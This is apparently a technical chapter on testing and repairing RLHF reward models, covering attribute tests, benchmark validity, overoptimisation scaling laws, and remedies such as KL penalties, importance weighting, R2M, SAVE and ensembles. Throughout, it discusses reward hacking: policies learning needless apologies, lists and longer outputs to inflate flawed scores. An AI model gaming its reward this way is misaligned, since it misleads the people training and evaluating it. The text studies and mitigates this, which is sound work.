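Rewording tests have a more basic limit because they only test changes that should make no difference. A reward model that adds a point for every apology, whatever its wording, will pass them all. Finding that error requires a change that people do respond to, such as removing the apology or altering the situation, as PairPref does for assistants.

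### Changing one attribute at a time

To measure the effect of an apology directly, a developer can write two versions of a response that differ only in whether they apologise, then score both and have people compare them. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the judges' votes into the apology's effect for people. Subtracting this effect from the difference between the model's two scores gives the model's bias. For the reward model that learned about apologies only from real mistakes, the results would be:

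| | Real mistake | Imagined mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who prefer the apology | 73% | 27% |
| Effect for people | +1 | −1 |
| Effect on the model's score | +1 | +1 |
| Model's bias | 0 | +2 |

A developer who tested only real mistakes would find no bias. Pooling the two contexts would give a bias of 1, which is wrong for both. The test can therefore miss or misstate a bias if the developer chooses the contexts poorly. It also needs human votes in each context, because the model's scores alone would show that it rewards apologies but not whether that matches human preferences.

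Scale is one of three practical problems that can distort the measurement. Some reward models learn from ratings rather than comparisons, and even those that learn from comparisons can be overconfident, so a gap of 2 in the model's scores may not mean the same as a gap of 2 in people's votes. A developer can use ordinary comparisons to find the multiplier that makes the model's gaps best predict the votes, then apply it before subtracting. This step does not change the sign of the effect.

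An edit also rarely changes only one feature. Adding an apology, for example, makes the response longer. Suppose the apology raises the score by 1 and a neutral sentence of the same length raises it by 0.3. The developer might conclude that the apology itself adds 0.7, but this assumes that the effects of length and apology add up. If a language model makes the edits, it may also leave traces of its own style, so it should rewrite both versions to put those traces in each.

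The third problem is that every attribute and context needs new votes. Many researchers measure correlations in existing data instead. Oprea and Bâra, for example, examined how scores vary with length, refusal and toxicity. They found that each feature had only a weak effect by itself, but interactions between features influenced what the model learned. A weak average correlation is therefore poor evidence that a feature does not matter.

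Researchers don't need to collect new votes when people are obviously indifferent between the answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which have several equally good answers. To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, by a margin larger than the spread among the correct answers' scores. A large arbitrary preference for "red" over "green" therefore counts against the model.

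### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Single-attribute tests cover only the features that a developer thought to change. Testing on another dataset changes many things at once, including some that nobody thought of. Le and colleagues used this kind of test on *weak-to-strong* training, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one. This setup simulates a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

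Le and colleagues used three datasets about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). For each dataset, they trained a small "teacher" model on half of the training data with its original labels, then used it to label the other half for a larger "student" model. The Llama teacher had 1 billion parameters and the Qwen teacher 1.7 billion, and both students had 8 billion. They then tested every student on its own dataset and on the other two of the same kind, without further training.

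Let T(S, E) be the accuracy of a teacher trained on dataset S and tested on dataset E, and let M(S, E) be the same for its student. For a new dataset N, the two main measures are

absolute gain = M(S, N) − T(S, N),

net transfer score = absolute gain − max(0, T(S, S) − M(S, S)).

The second measure subtracts any accuracy that the student lost on its own dataset. For example, a method called SEAM has the large model write reasons about each pair before the small one chooses the label. A Llama student trained this way on HelpSteer3 was 9.95 points more accurate than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful but 15.67 points less accurate on HelpSteer3, so its net transfer score was −5.72.

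In the following cases, the student beat its teacher on the dataset it was trained on but did no better than the teacher, or worse, on another:

| Student | Training method | Trained on | Gain there | Tested on | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | SEAM | PKU-SafeRLHF | +3.36 | Anthropic Harmless | −8.49 |
| Qwen | SEAM | PKU-SafeRLHF | +3.36 | RAIL | −2.67 |
| Qwen | Anchoring | HelpSteer3 | +0.33 | Anthropic Helpful | −2.61 |
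| Qwen | Rewarding confidence | PKU-SafeRLHF | +1.23 | Anthropic Harmless | −0.39 |
| Llama | Plain | Anthropic Harmless | +3.09 | RAIL | 0.00 |

The first three differences are larger than the variation between repeated runs, but the smallest are not. Plain training, which simply fits the teacher's labels, rarely failed in this way and beat the teacher in 22 of 24 transfers.

However, beating the teacher is a low standard, because a new dataset can lower the teacher's accuracy too. The plain Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 was 75.7% accurate on that dataset but only 54.4% accurate on Anthropic Helpful, where guessing would give 50%. Its absolute gain on Anthropic Helpful was still positive, at 1.46 points, because its teacher was only 53.0% accurate. Anyone using these measures should therefore report the accuracies as well.

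### Representation anchoring

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset overwrites general features that the large model learned earlier and replaces them with features specific to that dataset. Their remedy, *representation anchoring*, keeps a frozen copy of the model from before this training and adds a penalty:

loss = preference loss + λ · (mean squared difference between the internal states of the student and the copy).

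The penalty covers both responses in a pair but not the prompt, and in the main version it applies only to the model's last layer. The weakest setting tried, λ = 0.0001, worked best. Stronger anchoring made the student learn too slowly from the new labels.

Anchoring raised the Llama student's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%. It was best or tied for best among four methods in 41 of 60 comparisons covering gains on the original dataset, absolute gains and net transfer scores. That count somewhat overstates its advantage, because absolute gains and net transfer scores are equal whenever a student at least matches its teacher on the original dataset, as every anchored student did. On accuracy alone, anchoring was best in about 11 of the 24 transfers. It still seems useful, since its students also chose the best of four responses more often than those trained by the plain method.

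The drop of 2.61 points on Anthropic Helpful persisted at every strength of anchoring and in every layer tested. Poor labels from the teacher cannot fully explain the drop, because a large Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored 58.4% on Anthropic Helpful, also below the small teacher's 59.4%. Across all 24 transfers, anchored students were on average 5.45 points less accurate than a large model trained on the new dataset's own labels. Le and colleagues attribute 5.22 of those points to the change of dataset and 0.23 to the teacher's labels.

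In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the shift affects the teachers instead. They trained small models on one kind of data and had them label another, unfamiliar kind. They then trained a large model on those labels and tested it on the same unfamiliar kind of data. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs with 19 kinds of visual corruption, the large model was less accurate than the small one for 11 of the 19 kinds.

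In one experiment, small models were trained on helpfulness comparisons and then used to label harmlessness comparisons. A large model learned directly from those labels, without a separate reward model, and GPT-4o judged its responses. With plain training, the large model's win rate was 61.4%, compared with 59.8% for the small model and 67.0% for a large model trained on the true labels. Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, raised the large model's win rate to 64.0% by combining three small models and learning how much to trust each.

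RAVEN addresses labels from teachers working beyond their ability. Le and colleagues' breakdown suggests that improving these labels would do little for a reward model applied to another dataset, because most of the loss remains even when the original labels are correct.

### Why a drop between datasets is ambiguous

When accuracy falls on a new dataset, the reward model may have learned the wrong features, or the new labellers may apply a different standard. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate these causes. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens and its preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. HelpSteer3's labels combine graded judgements from several annotators, Anthropic Helpful's record a single choice between two responses, and UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4.

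The Qwen student trained with SEAM fitted HelpSteer3 worst (64.2% accuracy) but did best on Anthropic Helpful (67.6%). The large model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored 79.2% and 58.4%, respectively. It is hard to tell why. HelpSteer3's annotators may value something that Anthropic's do not, or a close fit to HelpSteer3 may depend on features that predict preference only in long conversations.

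Extra labels can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a reward model trained on dataset A agrees with A's judges on 75% of A's held-out pairs, but with B's judges on only 60% of B's pairs. The developer then has A's judges label a sample of B's pairs under A's rules, with two judges per pair. The table shows which results would point to each explanation.

| On B's pairs | Model agrees with A's judges | A's judges agree with B's | A's judges agree with one another |
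|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned the wrong features | 63% | 90% | 90% |
| B's judges apply another standard | 75% | 70% | 90% |
| B's pairs are close calls | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The figures in the first two rows assume that the model's disagreements with A's judges are unrelated to the disagreements between A's judges and B's. With 400 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points or less, which is enough to distinguish 63% from 75%. Real results will often mix the patterns from different rows.

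In the first row, the model fails by the standard it was meant to learn, as expected if connectivity between the datasets is low. The cause could be a spurious feature, or a genuine one whose value to A's judges changes on B's prompts. Editing one attribute at a time in responses from B, and having A's judges label the results, would distinguish the two. In the second row, the model has transferred well, and retraining it on B's labels would replace A's standard with B's. In the third row, the model predicts A's judges as well as they predict one another, so the drop is not evidence against the model.

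### Does benchmark accuracy predict a good policy?

Developers often choose a reward model using public benchmarks, which combine many small datasets into one score. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The best model in Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognising answers that stay on topic but only 66.3% at checking precise instructions, such as a ban on the letter "u".

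In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) later tested newer general-purpose models as judges on a version with two responses per prompt, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5 scored 93.4% without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 93.1% with it, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.0%. If a model's comparisons of the good response with each of the three bad ones were independent, 93% on pairs would correspond to about 80% on sets of four. The newer scores are therefore not clearly better than Skywork's.

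How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts a policy's quality depends on how developers use the reward model. In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 responses per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the RewardBench 2 score and average performance on other tasks.

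The benchmark was much less informative when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning. Very low scores were some indication that a policy would perform poorly, but reward models that scored between 49.8% and 68.5% produced about equally good policies. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when their training prompts differed. In these cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy at all. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a leading reward model rather than use the model itself.

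Other benchmarks have had similar problems. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests preferences that vary between users, reports that its scores match results from both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning more closely than other benchmarks' scores do.

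Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing between replies. The models scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. When Lai and colleagues used each model to train the same policy, the reward rose steadily in both cases, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved and the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. They also checked the models' reasons against reference explanations to find *spurious correctness*, where a model makes the correct choice for unsound reasons, such as preferring a comforting reply for its bullet points rather than its empathy. On HelpSteer3, this occurred in 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's.

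Two models are too few to establish that bad reasons caused the collapse, and the reasons a model writes may not have determined its choice. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the other models' explanations matched them. Its rate of spurious correctness, 5.6%, was the lowest of all the models tested, perhaps because the test partly measured its agreement with itself.

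Benchmarks also count every wrong ranking equally, although some matter far more than others in training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy trained by small steps. If the possible responses share no features, the policy's preference for a response y grows at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − average reward),

where π(y) is the current probability of y. An error about a response that the policy almost never produces therefore has little effect at first.

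Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose that a policy gives a bad response worth 0 in 50% of cases, a mediocre one worth 0.5 in 49% and an excellent one worth 1 in 1%. The average reward is 0.255, so the policy's preference for the mediocre response grows at a rate of 0.12, while its preference for the excellent one grows at only 0.007. The policy may then settle on mediocre responses for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at 0, the rates become −0.005 for the mediocre response and 0.010 for the excellent one, so the policy moves towards the excellent response instead.

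Shang and colleagues used this analysis to weight ranking errors by the harm they would do to a particular policy. The weighted accuracy usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy, although its correlation with quality was sometimes still weak.

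## What happens when a policy is optimised against the reward model

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of responses. Optimising a policy against the reward model favours the responses that score highest, including those the model overrates. An error too rare to matter in a benchmark can therefore become common in the policy's outputs.

### How selection multiplies a rare error

The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picks one of n responses, because the language model itself doesn't change. Suppose a user insists that a correct sum is wrong, 10% of the assistant's responses apologise anyway, and the reward model always ranks those highest. With 16 responses, the chance that none apologises is 0.9^16, or about 19%, so the reward model picks a needless apology about 81% of the time.

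If a reward model scores needless apologies above all other responses, but only 1% of responses contain one, the error hardly affects held-out accuracy. But when the reward model is used to pick the best of 100 responses, it would pick a needless apology 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the 100 contains one.

| n | Divergence (nats) | Needless apologies selected, if 10% at the start | Needless apologies selected, if 1% at the start |
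|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 34% | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 81% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.62 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The second column gives the KL divergence between the selected responses and the model's ordinary ones, in units called nats. If no two responses tie, it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive this, let u be the share of the model's responses that score lower than a given response. Selection multiplies that response's probability by n · u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

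### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

Suppose developers use reinforcement learning instead, with a reward model that adds 1 point for a needless apology although people's preferences would subtract 1, and the responses are otherwise equal. With a KL penalty of strength β = 2, optimisation raises the share of responses with needless apologies from 10% to 15%. With β = 0.5, it raises the share to 45%, whereas a correct score would have lowered it to 1.5%. A stronger penalty reduces the damage, but it also limits every improvement, and needless apologies still become more common.

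The penalty also gives little protection against bad behaviour that the starting model already shows fairly often. If the starting model shows a behaviour with probability p, a policy can adopt it in every response with a KL divergence of only log(1/p) nats. That is 2.3 nats for a behaviour seen in 10% of responses, 4.6 for 1% and 13.8 for one in a million. A limit of 5 nats would therefore allow a policy to always apologise needlessly if the starting model does so in 1% of responses, but would prevent it from always giving an excellent answer that the starting model produces once in a million responses.

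### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how true reward changes as a policy's score rises. Human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

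The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

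Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so a safe limit for one method may not suit the other. Adding a KL penalty affected the gold score much as stopping training early did, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

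Since the gold standard was itself a reward model, the experiments could not detect errors it shared with the proxies. If both had scored apologies too highly, for example, the gold score would have risen as the policy apologised more.

### Why true reward can fall

Random error alone doesn't easily explain the fall. Suppose a proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, with both the reward and the noise normally distributed. The expected true reward then rises with the score, at a rate equal to the true reward's share of the score's variance. If the reward and the noise have equal variance, the expected true reward rises by half of any gain in score. Noise of this kind makes optimisation less effective but doesn't cause the expected true reward to fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall must have another cause, such as a different distribution of noise.

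One possible cause is a feature that helps at first but hurts as the policy produces more of it. Suppose that after a real mistake one apology is worth 1 point, but a second makes the response grovelling and removes that point. The reward model can only add the same weight for each apology. At the start, 50% of responses contain no apology, 45% contain one and 5% contain two. The weight that best fits unlimited comparisons between random pairs of these responses is about 0.56. The table shows what happens when a policy optimises this score under two strengths of KL penalty (percentages are rounded).

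| | No apology | One | Two | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Penalty of 0.49 | 21% | 59% | 21% | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Penalty of 0.245 | 5% | 45% | 50% | 0.82 | 0.45 |

Moderate optimisation raises true reward because it mostly replaces responses that don't apologise with ones that apologise once. Further optimisation replaces single apologies with double ones, and true reward falls back to its starting level.

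### Later findings on data and divergence

Overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of true reward. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

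Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no policy can gain more than

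σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The bound has two parts because either the budget or the data can be the limiting factor. A policy that moves K nats from its starting point can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K). M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those that suit the prompt.

If 1% of responses suit a given prompt, the gain is at most 3.3 standard deviations with 10,000 comparisons and 4.5 with a million. This hundredfold increase in data raises the useful KL budget by only about 4.6 nats, from 5.3 to 9.9.

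Aouad and colleagues tested this pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. However, the theory treats each response separately and gives it the same reward for every prompt it suits. It has no features that responses could share, or that could raise the reward for one prompt and lower it for another, so it cannot show whether a large dataset covers the right contexts.

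### Reweighting old comparisons for a new policy

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why even unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's responses may not produce the best reward model for a later policy. If a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, training finds the best approximation for the responses in its data. A different approximation may be best once the policy's responses change.

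In the example with two apologies, the weight of 0.56 is already the result of unlimited data from the starting policy, so more of that data would not change it. Once half of the policy's responses contain two apologies, the best weight is −0.56, because most of the informative pairs now compare one apology with two. A reward model that could give one apology and two apologies separate values would not have this problem, provided the data included enough of both.

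Their remedy, *importance weighting*, trains the reward model again on the old comparisons but counts each pair according to how likely the current policy is to produce it. The weight for a pair of responses A and B to prompt x is

w = [π_now(A | x) · π_now(B | x)] / [π_start(A | x) · π_start(B | x)],

where π_now and π_start are the probabilities under the current and starting policies. In the example, a comparison between one apology and two now counts 10 times as much, and a comparison between none and one counts a tenth as much. Minimising the weighted loss changes the weight per apology from 0.56 to −0.56 without any new labels.

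In theory, developers should retrain the reward model after every change to the policy, but this would take too long. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain it after every 100,000 training samples. They also measure the KL penalty from the policy at the latest retraining, since the reward model should now be more accurate near that policy.

They first tried this on a toy problem with a deliberately simple reward model. Ordinary training stagnated, but the reweighted version came close to the best possible policy in three rounds. They then trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and answer chatbot requests, with a gold model providing the preferences. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

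| Task | Policy | Standard method | Reweighted, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several runs. The improvement also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model, with the win rate on summaries rising from 57.0% to 70.4%. Three rounds took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for standard training.

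It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the weights. In a separate test, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons. Changing only the reference point of the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. The new reference point may therefore account for most of the improvement, although each result comes from a single run.

### When the weights become unreliable

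The weight for a pair is the product of the probability ratios for every token in both responses, so it can become extremely large or small, and a few comparisons can dominate the training. If the current policy gives each of 200 tokens 1.05 times the probability that the starting policy did, the weight is about 17,000.

Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reward model's extra loss, and this bound grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. The part of the bound that depends on chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so if the largest possible weight is ten times as large, keeping that part the same requires a hundred times as many comparisons. Even with the modest weights in the apology example, 1,000 weighted comparisons between responses with different numbers of apologies are equivalent, by a standard measure, to only about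 120 unweighted ones.

To make training stable, the researchers flattened the weights. In their main language-model experiments, they limited each weight to at most 10 and then raised it to the power of 0.001. A comparison could therefore count at most about 1.002 times its original amount. A pair with 200 tokens, each of which had become 5% less likely, would still count about 0.99 times its original amount. Because the weights were almost equal, the experiments provide little evidence of what the full correction would achieve. Milder flattening, with powers up to 0.03, gave broadly similar results.

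The method also requires the starting policy's probability for every response, which developers may not have if the comparisons came from elsewhere. If no pair in the data includes a needless apology, no choice of weights will show how people would judge one.

### Feeding the policy's internal states to the reward model

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) describes an actual case much like the apology example. The reward model had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy learned to apologise to get the inflated scores, and training collapsed. The paper illustrates the case but reports no numbers for it.

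The R2M method gives the reward model access to the policy's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. A small added module extracts information from these states and combines it with the reward model's usual representation of the response. During training, the policy writes several responses to each prompt. R2M treats the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser, then updates the added module and the final scoring layer. Another term in the loss widens the differences between the scores.

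With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on a chatbot benchmark from 28.4% to 34.5%. The reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%, so the states seem to carry useful information.

Hidden states may help to identify responses that exploit the reward model. Huang and colleagues sorted responses by hand into normal and exploitative ones. The average similarity of hidden states was 0.75 among normal responses, 0.67 among exploitative ones and 0.45 between the two groups. However, a difference between the groups does not show which one people prefer, and R2M gets its labels from the reward model's own scores.

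If that model gives needless apologies the highest scores, they become the preferred responses in the new training pairs. Training on these pairs pushes the apologies' scores up, so the update can strengthen the original error. Huang and colleagues do not report whether R2M would have prevented the collapse in their apology case.

### Learning from responses above and below an average

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem with always pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. In one example, a prompt asked for the topic of a passage, and the policy gave two correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which scored 7.469 and 7.719. Treating one as better would teach the reward model to prefer one wording over another.

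The SAVE method trains an extra output to predict the average score of the current policy's responses to each prompt. It treats responses that score above this average as good and those below it as bad. In the example, the predicted average was 5.375, so both answers counted as good. Early in training, SAVE also ignores responses that score close to the average, then gradually includes them.

Across six reward-model benchmarks, SAVE raised average accuracy from 76.0% to 77.3%. Further training on fixed preference data reached 76.4%, and pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses reached 76.1%. When SAVE kept the policy fixed, accuracy was 76.5%, which suggests new responses from a changing policy helped. A fresh policy trained with the improved reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 54.2%, compared with 51.7% for one trained with the original. These gains are small and come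 from automatic tests of models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, with no human judges.

SAVE can still reinforce a wrong valence. Suppose 10% of responses apologise needlessly, each apology adds 1 point, and the responses otherwise score the same. The apologetic responses then score 0.9 points above the average and the plain ones 0.1 below it. By halfway through training, SAVE includes all responses, however close they are to the average, so it would label the apologetic responses good and the plain ones bad.

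Wang and Wu's group argue that optimisation produces useful training examples because it moves the policy towards responses that the reward model misjudges. That is also a good reason to have people label those responses, which SAVE does not do.

### What new information each remedy brings

The remedies differ in whether they add new responses and where the labels for those responses come from.

| Remedy | New responses | New labels |
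|---|---|---|
| Stronger KL penalty | None | None |
| Importance weighting | None | None |
| R2M | From the current policy | From the reward model's scores |
| SAVE | From the current policy | From the reward model's scores |
| Fresh human comparisons | From the current policy | From people |

Importance weighting is useful when the old comparisons contain the answer but the relevant ones have too little influence, as with the rare pairs that compare one apology with two. R2M and SAVE may help when the reward model is mostly right and its own scores can be used to make it more consistent. None of these methods can establish whether a feature is good or bad if no human label has tested it. Ensembles of reward models can't either, though disagreement among them may show where a label is needed.

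New human comparisons can show whether people like a feature that the reward model overrates, and optimisation makes these comparisons more informative by making such features common. If a feature appears in 0.1% of the starting policy's responses, then on average fewer than one of 400 random pairs will contain exactly one response with the feature. If optimisation raises its frequency to 50%, about 200 of the 400 pairs will. If people prefer the response with the feature in 27% of those 200 pairs, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the developer can be confident that people dislike the feature.

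Developers should not wait until every response has the feature, because comparing the policy's own responses would then no longer test it. If 99% of responses had the feature, only about 8 of the 400 pairs would contain one response with it and one without. Developers can avoid this problem by comparing the current policy's responses with those of an earlier policy, or with edited versions that lack the feature.

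One round of correcting the reward model is unlikely to be enough, since a policy trained on the corrected model may find other responses that the model overrates. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds, using a gold model to provide the labels. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most robust approach, although it left less flexibility for optimisation.

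## What to do when deployment goes beyond the training cases

Repeated rounds of human comparisons can correct a reward model's scores for the kinds of response that people have judged. After release, users keep making requests unlike those covered by the comparisons, and the system may use the scores to select replies or control a robot without human supervision. It can act on the score, abstain, ask a person or wait for retraining, but to choose sensibly it needs some signal that the case is new.

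### Distance from the training comparisons

A case's distance from the training data can signal that a learned reward feature may not hold, but surface similarity is a poor measure of that distance. A request in an unfamiliar language may raise no new question about when to apologise. A user who wrongly insists that a sum is mistaken writes much the same words as a user who is right, but only the second should get an apology.

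A better measure is how well the training comparisons pin down the score. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, includes one that works this way, the Bayesian linear head. It represents each response as a list of numbers z and scores it with a weighted sum of those numbers. The uncertainty of the score is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

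The sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The uncertainty is low for features that often differed within the training pairs and high for combinations of features that never did.

Suppose z records only whether a response admits a real error and whether it apologises, and that the two occurred together in all 1,000 training pairs, as in the earlier example. With λ = 1, a response with both has an uncertainty of 0.03, while an apology without a real error has an uncertainty of 0.71, which stays the same however many more of these training pairs are added. But if z recorded only the apology, the uncertainty would be 0.03 in both cases and the method would not flag the apology without a real error, because it can detect a difference only if the model's internal representation includes it.

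*RewardUQ* tested this method and three others on RewardBench. The Bayesian head did best in most settings but did worse than an ensemble when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. The tests used fixed responses, and no policy was optimised for high scores.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses a measure closer to what a deployed system needs. It ranks test cases by estimated uncertainty and checks prediction accuracy on the more certain half. However, the method calibrates its uncertainty estimates on 20% of the training data, and that calibration may not hold for new kinds of cases.

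### Three models that disagree

Another signal is disagreement among reward models that fit the training data equally well. The three pairs of weights that fitted every comparison of admissions and apologies scored an apology made when there was no real error at 1, 0 and −1. A developer who keeps all three models needs a way to combine their scores.

| Combined score | Apology | Outcome if all three score a plain reply at 0 |
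|---|---|---|
| Average or median | 0 | Tie |
| Average minus the standard deviation | −1 | Plain reply wins |
| Lowest score | −1 | Plain reply wins |

Averaging the scores hides the disagreement between models, because the average would be the same if three models all scored the apology at 0. Using the lowest score means avoiding the apology, which is right if people dislike it but loses 1 point each time if they like it.

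The developer can settle the matter by asking people. One question may be enough if the standard is one person's judgement. If the standard is the preference of a whole population, the developer would need something like the 100 judges suggested earlier, because a single vote against the apology raises the probability of the third model only from 33% to 49%, assuming all three models were equally likely beforehand.

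Worst-case scoring can fail because each model's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, as *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out. Suppose the third model adds 10 to both replies, so that the apology scores 9 and the plain reply 10. Its preference is the same as before, but the lowest of the three scores is now 0 for both replies, so worst-case scoring no longer penalises the apology. To prevent this, the paper adds a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which centres the scores near zero.

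### Why an ensemble can be unanimous and wrong

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores a developer combines. To find out how much the members of an ensemble differ, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each copy saw. They then trained five reward models from each copy.

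On comparisons of summaries like those in training, the 25 largest reward models were almost equally accurate, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, and they overrated one another's top choices.

Ensembles of reward models helped, especially when their members had different pretraining. When the largest reward models selected summaries, the selected summary beat an ordinary one, as judged by an even larger reward model, 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with five models that shared pretraining, and 90% with five that had different pretraining. Using the lowest score in the ensemble generally did worse than the other ways of combining scores, although cautious rules had a slight advantage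 with smaller models on summaries.

The ensembles failed when all their members had learned the same bias. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers looked like lists, but after optimisation against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers did. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All the members scored these changes as improvements, so disagreement between them gave no warning. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles gauge uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that their members extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

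*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) proposed weight averaging, an alternative that takes less compute. A neural network's weights are all the numbers that training adjusts. Averaging them across several reward models produces one model, which takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. This works only if the models share pretraining, because otherwise their weights do not correspond to one another.

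In a simplified theory by Ramé and colleagues, a feature learned by a share p of training runs keeps a strength of p if you average the runs' scores, but p² if you average their weights. A quirk that appears in 20% of runs falls to 0.2 with score averaging and 0.04 with weight averaging. A feature that every run learns keeps its full strength either way. They describe such features as invariant across runs, which is different from being invariant across contexts. If all the apologies in the training data followed real mistakes, every run could learn to reward apologies everywhere.

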